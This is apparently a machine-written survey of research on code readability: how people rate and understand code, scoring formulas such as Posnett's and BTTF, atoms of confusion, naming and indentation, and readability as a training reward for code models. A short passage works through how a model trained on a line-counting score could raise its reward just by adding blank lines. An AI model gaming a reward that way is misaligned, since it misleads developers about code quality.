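# Is code readability the same for every reader and codebase?

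## What does it mean to call code readable?

Code readability is how easily a person can get information from source code, the text of a program in a language such as Python or Java. Developers read code to find a fault, add a feature or decide whether a colleague's change is safe. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, cites an estimate that developers read ten times as much code as they write, and a survey in which 95% of developers called understanding code an important part of their job.

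Most code is kept in a repository, which holds one project's code, documents, tests and history of changes. To change the project, a person or an AI model opens a pull request, which shows the lines it would add and remove. In code review, another person reads the proposal, comments on it, and may ask for a rewrite. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, then merges the change or rejects it. Reviewers mainly want to catch faults, but *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023), a study of pull requests, also treats review as the point at which a project should check readability.

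A convention is a shared way of writing code in a language, an organisation or a project. Some conventions are written down, such as those in PEP 8, the style guide for Python. Others are unwritten. For example, every file in a project may handle dates through the same small function.

### Ratings, tests and formatting

*Investigating the Readability of Test Code* (2024) notes that the literature has no generally accepted definition of "readability" and often uses the term interchangeably with "legibility" and "understandability". One way to measure readability is to ask people to rate code. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer had 120 students score 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5. They deliberately did not define "readability" formally because they wanted to capture the raters' own intuitions, so the scores reflect how easy the code seemed to read.

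Tested understanding, by contrast, is what a reader can show they grasped, measured by correct answers, time taken or faults found. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 experiments that compared ways of writing the same code. Of these, 45 measured correctness, 27 measured time and 30 measured opinion, with nine relying on opinion alone.

Developers' ratings of how easy code is to understand don't always match how well they can modify it. Zid, Zampetti and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on the Pythonic Functional Constructs’ Understandability*, asked 209 developers to modify short Python programs and, separately, to say which of two equivalent programs was easier to understand. One comparison was between lambdas (small unnamed functions written where the program needs them) and ordinary named functions. Only 6% of the developers found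 the lambda version easier, but the developers modified lambda code correctly almost as often as the ordinary code (53% versus 55% of the time).

Tests of understanding need care too, because understanding comes in degrees. Feitelson's scale runs from recognising words and structure, through parsing the grammar and following single instructions, to explaining the code's overall purpose. Someone can predict a program's output by mechanically stepping through it without knowing what it is for. Time and errors also seem to measure different things. In one experiment Feitelson describes, readers took a bit longer on loops that counted down than on loops that counted up, but made more mistakes on loops with unusual starting or stopping points. The suggested interpretation is that time reflects difficulty, while errors reflect how far the code departs from what people expect.

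Formatting is separate from both. Oliveira and colleagues use "legibility" for the visual side of code (spacing, indentation, line breaks) and "readability" for its structure and meaning, such as the choice of construct or the names of variables. The distinction is useful because legibility is easier to achieve. A formatting tool can impose one layout on a whole repository in seconds, but someone still has to decide whether a given calculation should be a loop.

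### What a reward does

AI models that write code learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several candidate programs for a task, and a checker gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. The reward includes no explanation, so the score has to reflect everything the developers want from the code.

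The number usually comes from running the program. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and found that rewards based on execution, meaning whether the code compiles and passes its tests, still dominate. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the right answer, regardless of how the code is worded.

Suppose three candidate programs all pass the tests and each earns a reward of 1. A popular family of training methods subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward. Each program ends up with 1 − 1 = 0, so the update favours none of them, even if one is five tidy lines and another is full of variables with names like `a1` and `a2`. Rewarding programs for passing tests therefore doesn't push a model towards or away from code that is hard to read.

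A developer who wants clear code therefore has to add something. A cautious version looks like this:

R = pass × (1 + λ · f)

Here *pass* is 1 if the tests succeed and 0 if they fail, *f* is a readability score between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much readability counts. The multiplication prevents a readable program from making up for failing the tests. A plain weighted sum could allow this, and Masud and colleagues advise against designs that do. Among programs that pass, *f* alone determines which one the model learns to write, so the result depends on what *f* takes as its input.

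### Three candidate targets

The oldest answer is that readability depends only on the code. Buse and Weimer formally describe it as a mapping from a code sample to a finite set of scores, which makes it a general score, f(code). To isolate low-level features, they showed raters snippets averaging 7.7 lines, without the surrounding program. They also distinguished readability from coding standards, which they saw mainly as a way to keep different developers' code uniform. A general score assumes that the average of many raters' scores ranks programs much as each rater would, and that a snippet would keep its rank in any project. If both assumptions hold, a general score takes by far the least work to measure, since one score serves everybody.

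A repository-specific score, f(code, repository), also takes in the project that the code will join. The same ten lines could earn a high mark in one project and a low mark in another. The assumption here is that the people who work on a project have absorbed its conventions, so that code which follows them costs those people less effort. The repository stands in for its readers, and it will be a poor stand-in for someone who arrived last week. This target also takes for granted that the conventions deserve to be followed. (A project can be consistently awful.)

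Readability can also be defined as f(code, reader), a reader-specific score. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) argue that if readability is the ease with which a program conveys information to a reader, it must depend on the reader as well as the program. They call models that use only the code "generalist" and models that also use the reader's own preferences "personalized". A personalized model has to learn from the few ratings a busy developer will supply, so that developer's judgements must be fairly consistent. Using a reader-specific score as a training target also requires knowing who will read the code, which is difficult because code tends to stay in use after its first reviewer has moved on.

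The general score is a special case of the other two. If the repository makes no difference, f(code, repository) reduces to f(code), and the same is true of the reader. Anyone who wants to add either input has to show that it matters, because adding it requires more data.

### One task, three versions

Take a list of customer orders and add up the amounts of the ones that customers have paid. In Python, a loop does it like this:

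```python
total = 0
for order in orders:
    if order.paid:
        total += order.amount
```

The program starts from zero, goes through the orders one at a time, and adds the amount whenever the order is paid. A compact expression does the same in one line:

```python
total = sum(order.amount for order in orders if order.paid)
```

And a project might have its own helper function for the job:

```python
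total = sum_where(orders, "amount", paid=True)
```

Python has no built-in `sum_where`. Somebody on the project wrote it in another file. All three versions leave the same number in `total`, so they pass the same tests, and they would also pass a formatter's check.

Which version is clearest depends a good deal on what the reader has seen before. *Lessons from Advent Of Code* (2023) describes training programming students to see at a glance that a loop of this shape sums the matching items. The teacher would train them to recognise the compact form instead if the course covered Java's equivalent, the Stream API. *Does Coding in Pythonic Zen Peak Performance?* (2022) lists an expression inside `sum()`, much like the one above, among nine idioms that mark fluent Python. The helper is an example of what Feitelson calls black-box use, where a person knows what a function does without looking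 at how it works. A maintainer who has typed `sum_where` a hundred times recognises it immediately, while someone new to the code has to open the other file or trust the name.

Here is how the three targets might rank the versions. The rankings are made up, though none of them is far-fetched.

| Target | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(code), average of many raters | loop | compact | helper |
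| f(code, repository), project that uses `sum_where` throughout | helper | compact | loop |
| f(code, repository), project full of plain loops, with no such helper | loop | compact | helper |
| f(code, reader), first-term student | loop | helper | compact |
| f(code, reader), fluent Python writer new to the project | compact | loop | helper |

A model trained on the first row learns to write loops everywhere, even in the project whose maintainers would reject the loop and ask for the helper.

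There is some evidence on the loop and the compact form. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, da Costa and da Costa (2026) gave 32 undergraduates short programs and asked them for the output. Two of the tasks, counting the zeros or the even numbers in a list, resemble the order example. The students took 55% longer with a list comprehension (a compact expression that builds a list) than with a loop, and their eyes kept returning to the dense line. Every program followed PEP 8, so formatting can't explain the gap.

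Zid and colleagues found a milder difference in the same direction. Developers changed comprehensions correctly 47% of the time and the equivalent loops 54% of the time. The difference depended on complexity, measured on a scale that starts at one and adds a point for each loop and each condition. In their fitted model, loops are safer to modify up to a score a little above 4, and comprehensions are safer beyond that. The order example would score 3, which is close to that point but still in the range where the loop is safer.

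*Imperative versus Declarative Collection Processing* (2022) found the opposite in Java. In its randomised trial, 20 participants worked out the results of operations on collections. They took 78% longer with loops than with the compact Stream versions, and made more errors.

### When a general score fails

Comparing the Python students with the Java participants doesn't show that different readers need different code. The languages, tasks and people all differ, and Java's compact form may be easier to read than Python's. To show that readers' needs differ, a study would have to give both groups the same two versions of the code.

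The difference that matters is a reversal, where one group of readers finds version A easier and another finds version B easier. Ordinary differences in skill don't produce a reversal. Suppose a novice needs 30 seconds to understand a loop and 45 to understand a compact version of the same code, while an expert needs 10 and 12. The expert is faster with both versions, and the gap between them is much smaller, but both readers understand the loop faster, so a general score that ranks it first is right for both.

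In symbols, let s(v, r) be how easy reader r finds version v. If

s(v, r) = q(v) + a(r)

where q belongs to the version and a to the reader's overall ability, then s(A, r) − s(B, r) = q(A) − q(B). The reader has dropped out, and everyone ranks A and B the same way. The gap can even stretch or shrink from reader to reader, as it does between this novice and this expert, without harm to the general score. What breaks the score is a change of sign.

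If the expert reads the compact version in 6 seconds instead of 12, the novice is still faster with the loop but the expert is now faster with the compact version, so no single ranking suits them both. Averaging their times still produces a ranking, but it depends on the mix of readers. In a group with 70% novices, the loop averages 24 seconds and the compact version about 33. With 10% novices, the averages are 12 and 9.9, so the compact version ranks first. The ranking switches at about 21% novices. A "general" score therefore mostly reflects who was in the sample, which matters for Buse and Weimer's study because 80 of its 120 raters were in first- or second-year courses.

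The same test applies to projects. If the maintainers of one repository do better with `sum_where` and the maintainers of another do better with the loop, f(code) must be wrong for one of the two groups.

Vitale and colleagues print a snippet that some developers scored 5 out of 5 and others 1 out of 5. Disagreement over a single snippet can't reveal a reversal, because a harsh rater may give low marks to everything, which the a(r) term accounts for. Showing a reversal requires the same people to rate at least two versions, and the difference must be larger than the variation in one person's own answers. It also matters whether the reversal is in ratings or in tested understanding. Opposite ratings may reflect taste, and a project can tolerate a mildly annoyed reviewer. If the reversal is in faults found, a model that writes code for one group leaves the other more likely to miss a mistake.

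## How well does one readability score match the average reader?

A general score uses only the code, so it can at best predict the average rating people would give. The better scores rank snippets roughly as the average rater would, and they follow that average more closely than a typical single rater does.

Most studies measure the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

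### From ratings to a score

Buse and Weimer developed a method that later researchers have mostly kept. They used a program to extract snippets from open-source Java projects. Each snippet held three consecutive simple statements, such as assignments or function calls, plus any surrounding comments, blank lines and headers. Every student rated every snippet for readability, producing 12,000 ratings.

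Buse and Weimer then averaged the ratings for each snippet. The averages formed two clumps with a dip at about 3.14, so they labelled the snippets below that point "less readable" and the others "more readable". They described each snippet with 25 numbers that a program can calculate, such as the average line length, the largest number of identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) on any one line, and the share of blank lines. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of numbers go with which label. A new snippet's score is the probability, according to the classifier, that it belongs with the "more readable" ones.

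The best classifiers put 75% to 80% of snippets in the right group. The scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average ratings. The students' own ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 with those averages, so the program matched the averages better than the typical student did. This is because each student's ratings mix shared judgement with personal taste and the occasional careless click. Averaging over 120 students cancels much of the taste and carelessness, and the classifier learns from what remains.

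Long lines and lines crowded with identifiers lowered the score most. Blank lines raised it and mattered more than comments did. The average length of identifiers hardly mattered.

### Three numbers are nearly enough

In 2011 Daryl Posnett, Abram Hindle and Premkumar Devanbu reduced the 25 numbers to three, using the same students' ratings. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, give the formula with its coefficients:

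z = 8.87 − 0.033V + 0.40L − 1.5H

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

L is the number of lines. V is the Halstead volume, which is the number of tokens (names, symbols, keywords and constants) multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different tokens. H is the entropy of the text in bits per character, which is higher when the code uses many different characters in more equal proportions.

Take the loop that adds up the paid orders. It has 18 tokens, 13 of them different, so V = 18 × log₂ 13 ≈ 66.6. It has four lines, and its entropy is about 3.78 with spaces and line breaks included. That gives z = 8.87 − 2.20 + 1.60 − 5.66 = 2.61, and a score of 0.93. Here are all three versions:

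| Version | Tokens (different) | V | L | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 18 (13) | 66.6 | 4 | 3.78 | 0.93 |
| compact | 16 (13) | 59.2 | 1 | 3.88 | 0.82 |
| helper | 12 (10) | 39.9 | 1 | 4.33 | 0.81 |

The loop scores highest, mostly because its three extra lines add 1.2 to z. The gap between the other two is too small to be meaningful, since a slightly different way of counting tokens could reverse it. The formula doesn't account for whether the project uses `sum_where` elsewhere.

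The formula is also sensitive to length. Pasting the same loop ten times in a row raises V to 666 and L to 40, which lowers the score to about 0.06. The resulting code is repetitive, but each copy is as clear as the original. The ratings behind the formula came from snippets of about seven lines, so there is no reason to expect its coefficients to suit a whole file.

### Longer code and more raters

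In *A General Software Readability Model*, Dorn collected ratings on a much larger scale, through an online survey in which 5,468 people rated 360 code samples. The samples were about 10, 30 or 50 lines long and written in Java, Python or CUDA (a language for programming graphics chips).

Buse and Weimer's score correlated only weakly (0.309) with the new average ratings. It gave 0% to a Python sample that two-thirds of the raters had marked 4 or 5, and 94% to a CUDA sample that two-thirds had marked 1 or 2. Most of the text in the CUDA sample was in comments, but these were mainly commented-out code.

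Dorn added features for how code looks on a screen. One treats the indentation of successive lines as a signal and measures its regularity with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into simple repeating waves. Others measure how well similar symbols line up in columns, how much of the screen each highlighting colour covers, and whether names contain English words. A model with seven of these features reached a correlation of 0.724 with the average ratings, compared with 0.512 for the mean rater. The score again did better than the typical rater, this time with longer code and a far more varied group of raters.

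Some of the gain came from better data. When Dorn retrained Buse and Weimer's older features on the new ratings, they came within 5% of the new model over all the samples, though the gap was 16% to 26% within single languages. The same method worked in all three languages, but the best features differed. Line length came closest to being universal, but it dropped out of the model for Python, where the number of identifiers per line mattered most.

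Dorn's score also has some connection with faults. Across ten Java projects, FindBugs, a tool that looks for likely bugs, flagged an average of 13.1% of low-scoring methods (Java's functions) and 8.5% of high-scoring ones. The pattern was reversed in two of the projects. Method length may explain some of the link, since longer methods have more room for both awkward lines and bugs.

By 2018, Simone Scalabrino and colleagues had extended readability models to include the code's wording, such as whether the comments match what the code does and whether its words are ambiguous. They had nine people rate each of 200 Java methods. Their model and its predecessors have since become the standard baselines for new models.

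### Measuring surprise

All of these models rely on what a program can count or match in the text, and they misjudge some code. Wang and Barr cite a well-known short program that finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets encoded in a string of letters. Five developers all rated its readability 1 out of 5, but four established models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of the code they had scored.

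Wang and Barr's own model, BTTF (for "Back To The Future"), uses a language model to find such oddities. They don't ask the language model for its opinion. They use it to measure surprisal, which is how unexpected a piece of code is given what comes before it:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the language model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprisal, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Dividing by length in bytes makes names of different lengths comparable, so a five-letter name with 10 bits of surprisal has 2 bits per byte. In one test, Wang and Barr kept the preceding code fixed and changed only a variable's name. A name that suited the context had the fewest bits, and vague, misleading and garbled names had progressively more.

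A single average for a whole file isn't much use. Wang and Barr cite an earlier study in which the average surprisal of a Java class was related to experts' judgements in the wrong direction, and the relationship changed once its authors allowed for the length of the code. BTTF therefore measures surprisal in particular places. It also uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that related names end up close together. These are its 11 features:

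| Kind | Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Operator density | operators per non-empty line |
| Surface | Decision density | comparisons per non-empty line |
| Surface | Expression–literal density | log(1 + operations and comparisons) − log(1 + values written out in the code) |
| Surface | Longest line | length of the longest line |
| Embedding | Computation and control patterns | number of groups that the assignments, operations, loops and conditions form by meaning |
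| Embedding | Identifier dispersion | how widely the meanings of the names scatter |
| Surprisal | Literal tail | average for the most surprising fifth of the written-out values |
| Surprisal | Identifier onset | surprisal at the start of each name |
| Surprisal | Assignment values | average for what stands to the right of the equals signs |
| Surprisal | Declaration variation | how much surprisal varies from one declaration to the next |
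| Surprisal | Short-name context | how much easier short names are to predict from 256 preceding tokens than from 32 |

Wang and Barr chose the 11 features from 228 candidates. In each of 200 rounds, they drew 70% of the samples from every dataset, fitted a model that drops unneeded features, and recorded which ones remained. They repeated this with 15 pairings of a language model and an embedding model, then kept the features at the top of the combined ranking. The final score is a weighted sum of these features, fitted with a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. All 11 weights are negative in all 15 pairings, so increasing any feature lowers the score.

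BTTF's score is easy to inspect. One of Buse and Weimer's snippets consists of three dense calls to a Java interface, and the students gave it 2.6 out of 5. BTTF also scores it low, and most of the penalty comes from operator density (−0.264) and surprising values (−0.118). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the snippet 18 out of 20. Its explanation included several of the same problems, but they barely affected the mark.

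None of the 12 candidate features about comments made the final list. The best ranked 44th, which is consistent with what Buse and Weimer found about comments and blank lines.

### What does a correlation of 0.638 mean?

Wang and Barr tested BTTF on 1,100 pieces of code from six datasets. They fitted the weights on five datasets, predicted the ratings in the sixth, and repeated this until each had taken its turn. Here are the correlations with the human ratings:

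| Dataset | What people rated | Posnett | Scalabrino | Dorn (rebuilt) | GPT-6.1 Sol | BTTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buse | 100 Java snippets | 0.751 | 0.690 | 0.603 | 0.206 | 0.674 |
| Scalabrino | 200 Java methods | 0.519 | 0.602 | 0.390 | 0.489 | 0.560 |
| Dorn | 360 samples, three languages | 0.470 | 0.586 | 0.618 | 0.521 | 0.552 |
| Schnappinger | 304 Java classes | 0.606 | 0.414 | 0.565 | 0.646 | 0.633 |
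| JetBrains | 119 Java snippets | 0.324 | 0.342 | −0.053 | 0.604 | 0.540 |
| MBJP | 17 Java programs | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.375 | 0.759 | 0.869 |
| Average | | 0.528 | 0.494 | 0.416 | 0.537 | 0.638 |

BTTF is the only one of these models that scores above 0.5 on every set of ratings. Two of the older models have the top result on the ratings they were built from (Posnett's on Buse, Dorn's on Dorn) but do much worse on the others. GPT-6.1 Sol ranges from 0.206 to 0.759, so a strong language model can agree well with one group's idea of readability and hardly at all with another's. However, it ran at its lowest reasoning setting, with one fixed prompt.

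As a rough guide, if the scores and ratings were both bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.638 would mean that BTTF would give the higher score to the better-rated of two random pieces of code about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result for a formula with 11 inputs, and it is the best available evidence that people from different studies share some idea of what clear code looks like.

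The test left each dataset out when fitting the weights, but the 11 features were chosen using all six datasets, as Wang and Barr acknowledge, so a completely new dataset would be a stricter test. The 0.638 is also the highest result among the 15 pairings, but the lowest was 0.617, so choosing the highest makes little difference.

The average also gives each dataset the same weight, whatever its size. MBJP has only 17 programs, rated by two people. An AI model wrote all of them and was told to make some readable and others confusing, so they should be easy to tell apart. Without MBJP, BTTF averages 0.592 and Posnett's three-number formula averages 0.534. BTTF's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol depends even more on particular datasets, and over three-quarters of it comes from Buse alone. On the four datasets other than Buse and MBJP, the two practically tie, with BTTF averaging 0.571 and GPT-6.1 Sol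 0.565.

Surprisal helps, but the surface features, which are plain counts, help more. Removing the five surprisal features lowers the average from 0.638 to 0.545, and removing the four surface features lowers it to 0.475.

The datasets mostly test how well a score ranks pieces of code that do different things, whereas a score used as a reward has to rank several programs written for the same task. Those programs will often be closer in readability than two random snippets from different projects, so they are presumably harder to rank. Wang and Barr suggest BTTF as a guide for training language models, but they don't report training one with it.

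### What the averages leave out

Every correlation in the table is with a pooled judgement, usually a plain average. Pooling hides who disagreed with whom, so a model fitted to these judgements can't show whether two readers would rank the same code in opposite orders.

The score matches individual readers much less closely than it matches the average. Buse and Weimer's score correlates at 0.71 with the average, and the average correlates at 0.55 with a typical student. If the student's personal taste is unrelated to the score's errors, the correlation between the score and that student is roughly the product, 0.71 × 0.55 ≈ 0.39. Better features could raise the first correlation but not the second, which depends on how much readers differ.

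Surprisal has a subtler limit. BTTF's language models learned from large collections of code and have only the nearby source as context. They therefore assign high surprisal to the name of a helper function that one project uses in every file, even though the project's maintainers would find the name completely unsurprising.

### Deliberate damage

Wang and Barr also tested BTTF on code they had deliberately made worse. They took 100 classes from well-maintained Java projects and 100 from Python projects and altered each in up to 13 ways. They removed comments and shortened, garbled or swapped names. They rewrote numbers in hexadecimal (base 16) or replaced them with sums of two new variables. They reversed conditions, replaced `for` loops with clumsier `while` loops, and folded single-use variables into the lines that used them. They also inserted code that never runs or has nothing to do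 with the task, and deleted about 40% of the line breaks.

BTTF gave the damaged version a lower score in 93.8% of the Java cases and 87.6% of the Python cases. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 95.5% and 92.7%, and the rebuilt Dorn model in 79.8% and 68.4%. Some older models had surprising gaps. Scalabrino's model, which was meant to account for wording, never lowered its score when garbled names replaced the real ones in Java.

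This comes closer to what a reward has to do, because it compares two versions of the same program. But nearly everyone would say that most of these changes make the code worse, and Wang and Barr took the expected direction from earlier research instead of asking people to rate the results. A score can pass by detecting obvious damage. It would still need to choose between a tidy loop and a tidy one-line expression, which is harder and might divide readers.

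The results for the milder changes suggest that this matters. Many developers choose to fold a single-use variable into the next line, and BTTF rated the result less readable in only 70.6% of the Java cases and 67.9% of the Python ones. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as badly, at 64.7% and 71.4%. BTTF was right on 60% of the `while` loops in Python, while GPT-6.1 Sol was right on all of them. BTTF did better than GPT-6.1 Sol on the hexadecimal numbers, catching 94.7% of them in Java and all of them in Python, compared with 42.1% and 53.3%.

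### Same score, different faults

A single score can also hide what is wrong with the code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written Python with code from five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, on 2,735 tasks. Some tasks came from real projects and some from LeetCode, a site for programming puzzles.

The AI-written code scored higher than the human version 57% of the time on the project tasks and 51% on the puzzles. The overall difference was statistically detectable but small, so who wrote the code made little difference to the score.

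Two of the researchers then read a sample of the pairs and noted what was wrong with the lower-scoring program in each. In the human code, they recorded missing comments 60 times, inconsistent style 58 times and redundant comments only 3 times. In the AI code, they recorded excessive complexity 48 times, redundant comments 24 times and missing comments 10 times. They also found unexplained calls to outside libraries, duplicate variables and unnecessary blank lines.

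These faults need opposite fixes, so a reviewer who hates clutter and a newcomer who wants explanations could reasonably rank the same two programs differently. The scorer was trained on Dorn's 360 samples, whose ratings Dorn collected long before AI models wrote much code. Its most accurate version classified 77.5% of those samples correctly. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss individual preferences and project norms.

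Blank lines show how training on a readability score could go wrong. In Buse and Weimer's data, code with more blank lines tended to get higher ratings, and blank lines do help when a person puts them between the steps of a calculation. Posnett's formula also rewards extra lines. If blank lines count towards L, the formula's line count, putting one after each of the first three lines of the order loop would raise the loop's score from 0.93 to about 0.98. A model trained on such a score can increase its reward just by adding blank lines, and adding blank lines is already one of the habits that Ye and colleagues found.

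### Steering a model by fixed criteria

Another approach defines readable code in advance instead of using ratings. In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) chose three criteria: plenty of comments, good names and low cyclomatic complexity (few branches and loops). Their method steers a model's behaviour while it writes, without changing its trained weights, but they still face the same problem of choosing a target.

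For each criterion, they wrote pairs of programs in which one was better and the other worse, such as the same function with and without a comment. They fed both to the model and recorded the difference in its hidden state, the long list of numbers that a layer of the model passes to the next. From many such differences they extracted one main direction per criterion. They also forced the three directions to be at right angles, to keep a push towards more comments from interfering with, say, the naming. As the model writes, the method adds all three to its hidden state h:

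h ← h + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃

Each d is a direction, and each c sets how hard to push the model in that direction. In three models with 13 to 15 billion parameters, stronger pushes made the models better at recognising code that met the criteria and more likely to produce it. Correctness fell by under 1% at the settings that Gao and colleagues recommend. That figure comes from multiple-choice questions about which of four programs is right, so it doesn't directly show how often the steered models write working code. Nobody rated the steered models' code for readability.

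Gao and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to judge readability by one universal standard, so they want users to set the strengths of the three criteria themselves. But the criteria are fixed, and the analysis allows only positive strengths. A user can ask for more comments but not fewer, which is unfortunate because Ye and colleagues often found redundant ones. The complexity criterion also favors one style. In the published example, which reverses the words in a sentence, the good version is a one-line chain of calls and the bad one is a loop. The Python students who read loops faster than list comprehensions might well find the loop more readable.

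Fixed criteria can also conflict with what AI agents, and perhaps programmers, mean by readable. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, examined 403 changes to Python code in which the AI agent's description mentioned readability or clarity. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% of them and fell in 9.7%. The Maintainability Index, a standard formula that combines size and complexity, got worse in 56.1%. The agents may have made the code harder to read, or they may have made it clearer in ways that added lines and branches. The study had no reader ratings or comprehension tests to show which.

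## Which properties of code help when understanding is tested?

The clearest results come from very small pieces of code. Six constructs led people to misread programs in both C and Java, and in experiments on naming, full words worked better than single letters. Properties like these are the best candidates for what makes code readable to everyone, and a general score could reward them. The evidence on indentation conflicts, and most metrics that can be computed automatically from code hardly predict whether a reader will understand it.

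### Atoms of confusion

An atom of confusion is the smallest piece of code that can make a person misread a program. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) count a reader as confused when the code's actual output differs from what the reader concluded it would be. For example, many people read the number in the C statement `x = 013` as thirteen, but the leading zero marks it as octal (base 8), so `x` is 11.

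Two of the researchers looked for candidates among winners of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where programmers compete to write the most confusing program they can. They picked 19 patterns. For each pattern, they wrote a few programs about four lines long and paired each with another that gave the same output without the pattern. They then asked 73 people to work out by hand what the programs would print.

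People made significantly more mistakes with 15 of the 19 patterns. The share of correct answers differed between the two versions by 60 percentage points for the octal number and by 10 for the pattern with the smallest effect of the 15, a bare number used as a condition (`if (4 % 2)`).

The patterns also matter in longer code. Gopstein and colleagues took four of the contest winners, tidied their layout and names, and made a second version of each with the atoms removed. The 43 people who traced these programs gave up a quarter as often on the versions without atoms and were five times as likely to get the whole output right. However, the contest entries had far more atoms to remove than ordinary code does.

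Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the short-program experiment with 132 computer science students, mostly in their first year. They tested 14 patterns, and each student predicted the output of up to seven programs. The students got 145 of 390 predictions wrong (37%) when the program contained a pattern, compared with 55 of 410 (13%) when it didn't. The error rate was therefore a little under three times as high with a pattern. The paper's odds ratio of 3.82 is larger because it compares the number of wrong answers per right answer.

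Here are nine of the patterns that both experiments tested. The effect in C is a coefficient, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.5 as large.

| Pattern | Example | Effect in C | Wrong in Java, with pattern | Wrong in Java, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octal number | `a = 013` | 0.60 | 80% | 45% |
| Logic in place of `if` | `a && f();` | 0.41 | 81% | 29% |
| Increment after use | `a = b++` | 0.34 | 55% | 9% |
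| Type conversion | `(int) 1.99f` | 0.29 | 57% | 5% |
| Increment before use | `a = ++b` | 0.16 | 50% | 27% |
| Missing braces | `if (a) f(); g();` | 0.14 | 41% | 13% |
| Conditional operator | `b = a == 3 ? 2 : 1` | 0.23 | 21% | 0% |
| Unstated precedence | `2 - 4 / 2` | 0.14 | 22% | 3% |
| Needless variable | `a = b`, where `a = 5` would do | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

The effects in the first six rows are statistically significant in both languages. Those of the conditional operator and unstated precedence are significant only in C, but the Java students did worse with them too. Each Java percentage is based on only 18 to 37 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Nobody in the Java study misread the needless variable, although the C researchers had suspected that it caused trouble.

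A wrong answer isn't always caused by the pattern being tested. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) had five students and nine professional programmers talk through eight of the C programs each. They made 17 mistakes, all on the confusing versions, but only ten came solely from the pattern being tested. Two students got `0 && 1 || 2` wrong, which was meant to test precedence, because they didn't know how C treats a bare 2 in a condition. One professional wrongly believed that "and" and "or" have equal precedence but still got it right, because the mistake didn't affect the answer. The students made 14 of the 17 mistakes, so the size of the benefit from the clearer versions varies, but neither group did better with the confusing versions.

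Evidence from real projects is mixed. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found about one atom every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, and a strong link between atoms and bug fixes. *Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems* (2024) found no effect of atoms on how often open-source Java code had defects. Its suggested explanations include differences between languages and between projects' style guides. Atoms are a better guide to what people will misread than to where the bugs are, because a developer who misreads a line may still catch the error by running the tests.

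### Surprise in the reader's brain

Experiments on comprehension give some support to the surprisal measure in Wang and Barr's score. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's perplexity with recordings of programmers' brain activity. Perplexity, like surprisal, is higher when the model assigns a token a lower probability.

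The recordings came from an earlier experiment that combined brain measurements with eye tracking. When the programmers looked at an atom, the front of the scalp showed a stronger positive signal about 600 milliseconds later. A similar signal appears when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible way. The language model's perplexity also jumped at the atoms, and larger jumps went with stronger brain signals.

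Abdelsalam and colleagues cite an experiment by Casalnuovo and colleagues that tested whether programmers reached the right answer, which a brain signal can't show. Programmers answered questions about versions of code that did the same thing but differed in perplexity, and they were slower and less accurate on the higher-perplexity versions. This result is more relevant to a reward than a correlation across unrelated snippets, because only the wording of the code changed.

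### Names

In 2006 Dawn Lawrie and colleagues asked more than 100 programmers to describe what 12 functions did. The functions used single letters, abbreviations or full words as names. Full words led to the best descriptions, but in many cases they had no statistically detectable advantage over abbreviations.

In 2017, Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find faults in code that used full words, abbreviations or single letters as names. Each developer worked with all three kinds of name. They were about 19% faster with full words than with letters or abbreviations, and abbreviations had no detectable advantage over letters.

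The two experiments had different results for abbreviations, perhaps because an abbreviation helps only a reader who can expand it. `amt` is probably clear in a program about orders, but `oa` could mean almost anything. Neither experiment found an overall advantage for short names, so a score that rates `order.amount` above `o.a` is fairly safe for both professionals and more mixed groups.

Rewarding longer names is a poor way to encourage informative ones. Average name length hardly mattered in Buse and Weimer's readability ratings, and a long name such as `theValueToBeUsed` can be as uninformative as a short one.

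### Indentation

In 1983, Richard Miara and colleagues tested novices and experienced programmers on a Pascal program with indents of zero, two, four or six spaces. Comprehension was highest with two to four spaces. In 2019, Jennifer Bauer and colleagues ran a modern version with 22 people, who worked out the output of Java snippets while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They found no sign that indentation depth affected comprehension or visual effort.

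In 2023, Johannes Morzeck and colleagues had ten students and ten professional developers work out which lines a set of `if` statements would print. On average, people took 179% longer when the code had no indentation.

The task probably explains some of the conflict. Indentation shows at a glance which `if` a line belongs to, so it helps more when the answer depends on that than when the work is mostly arithmetic.

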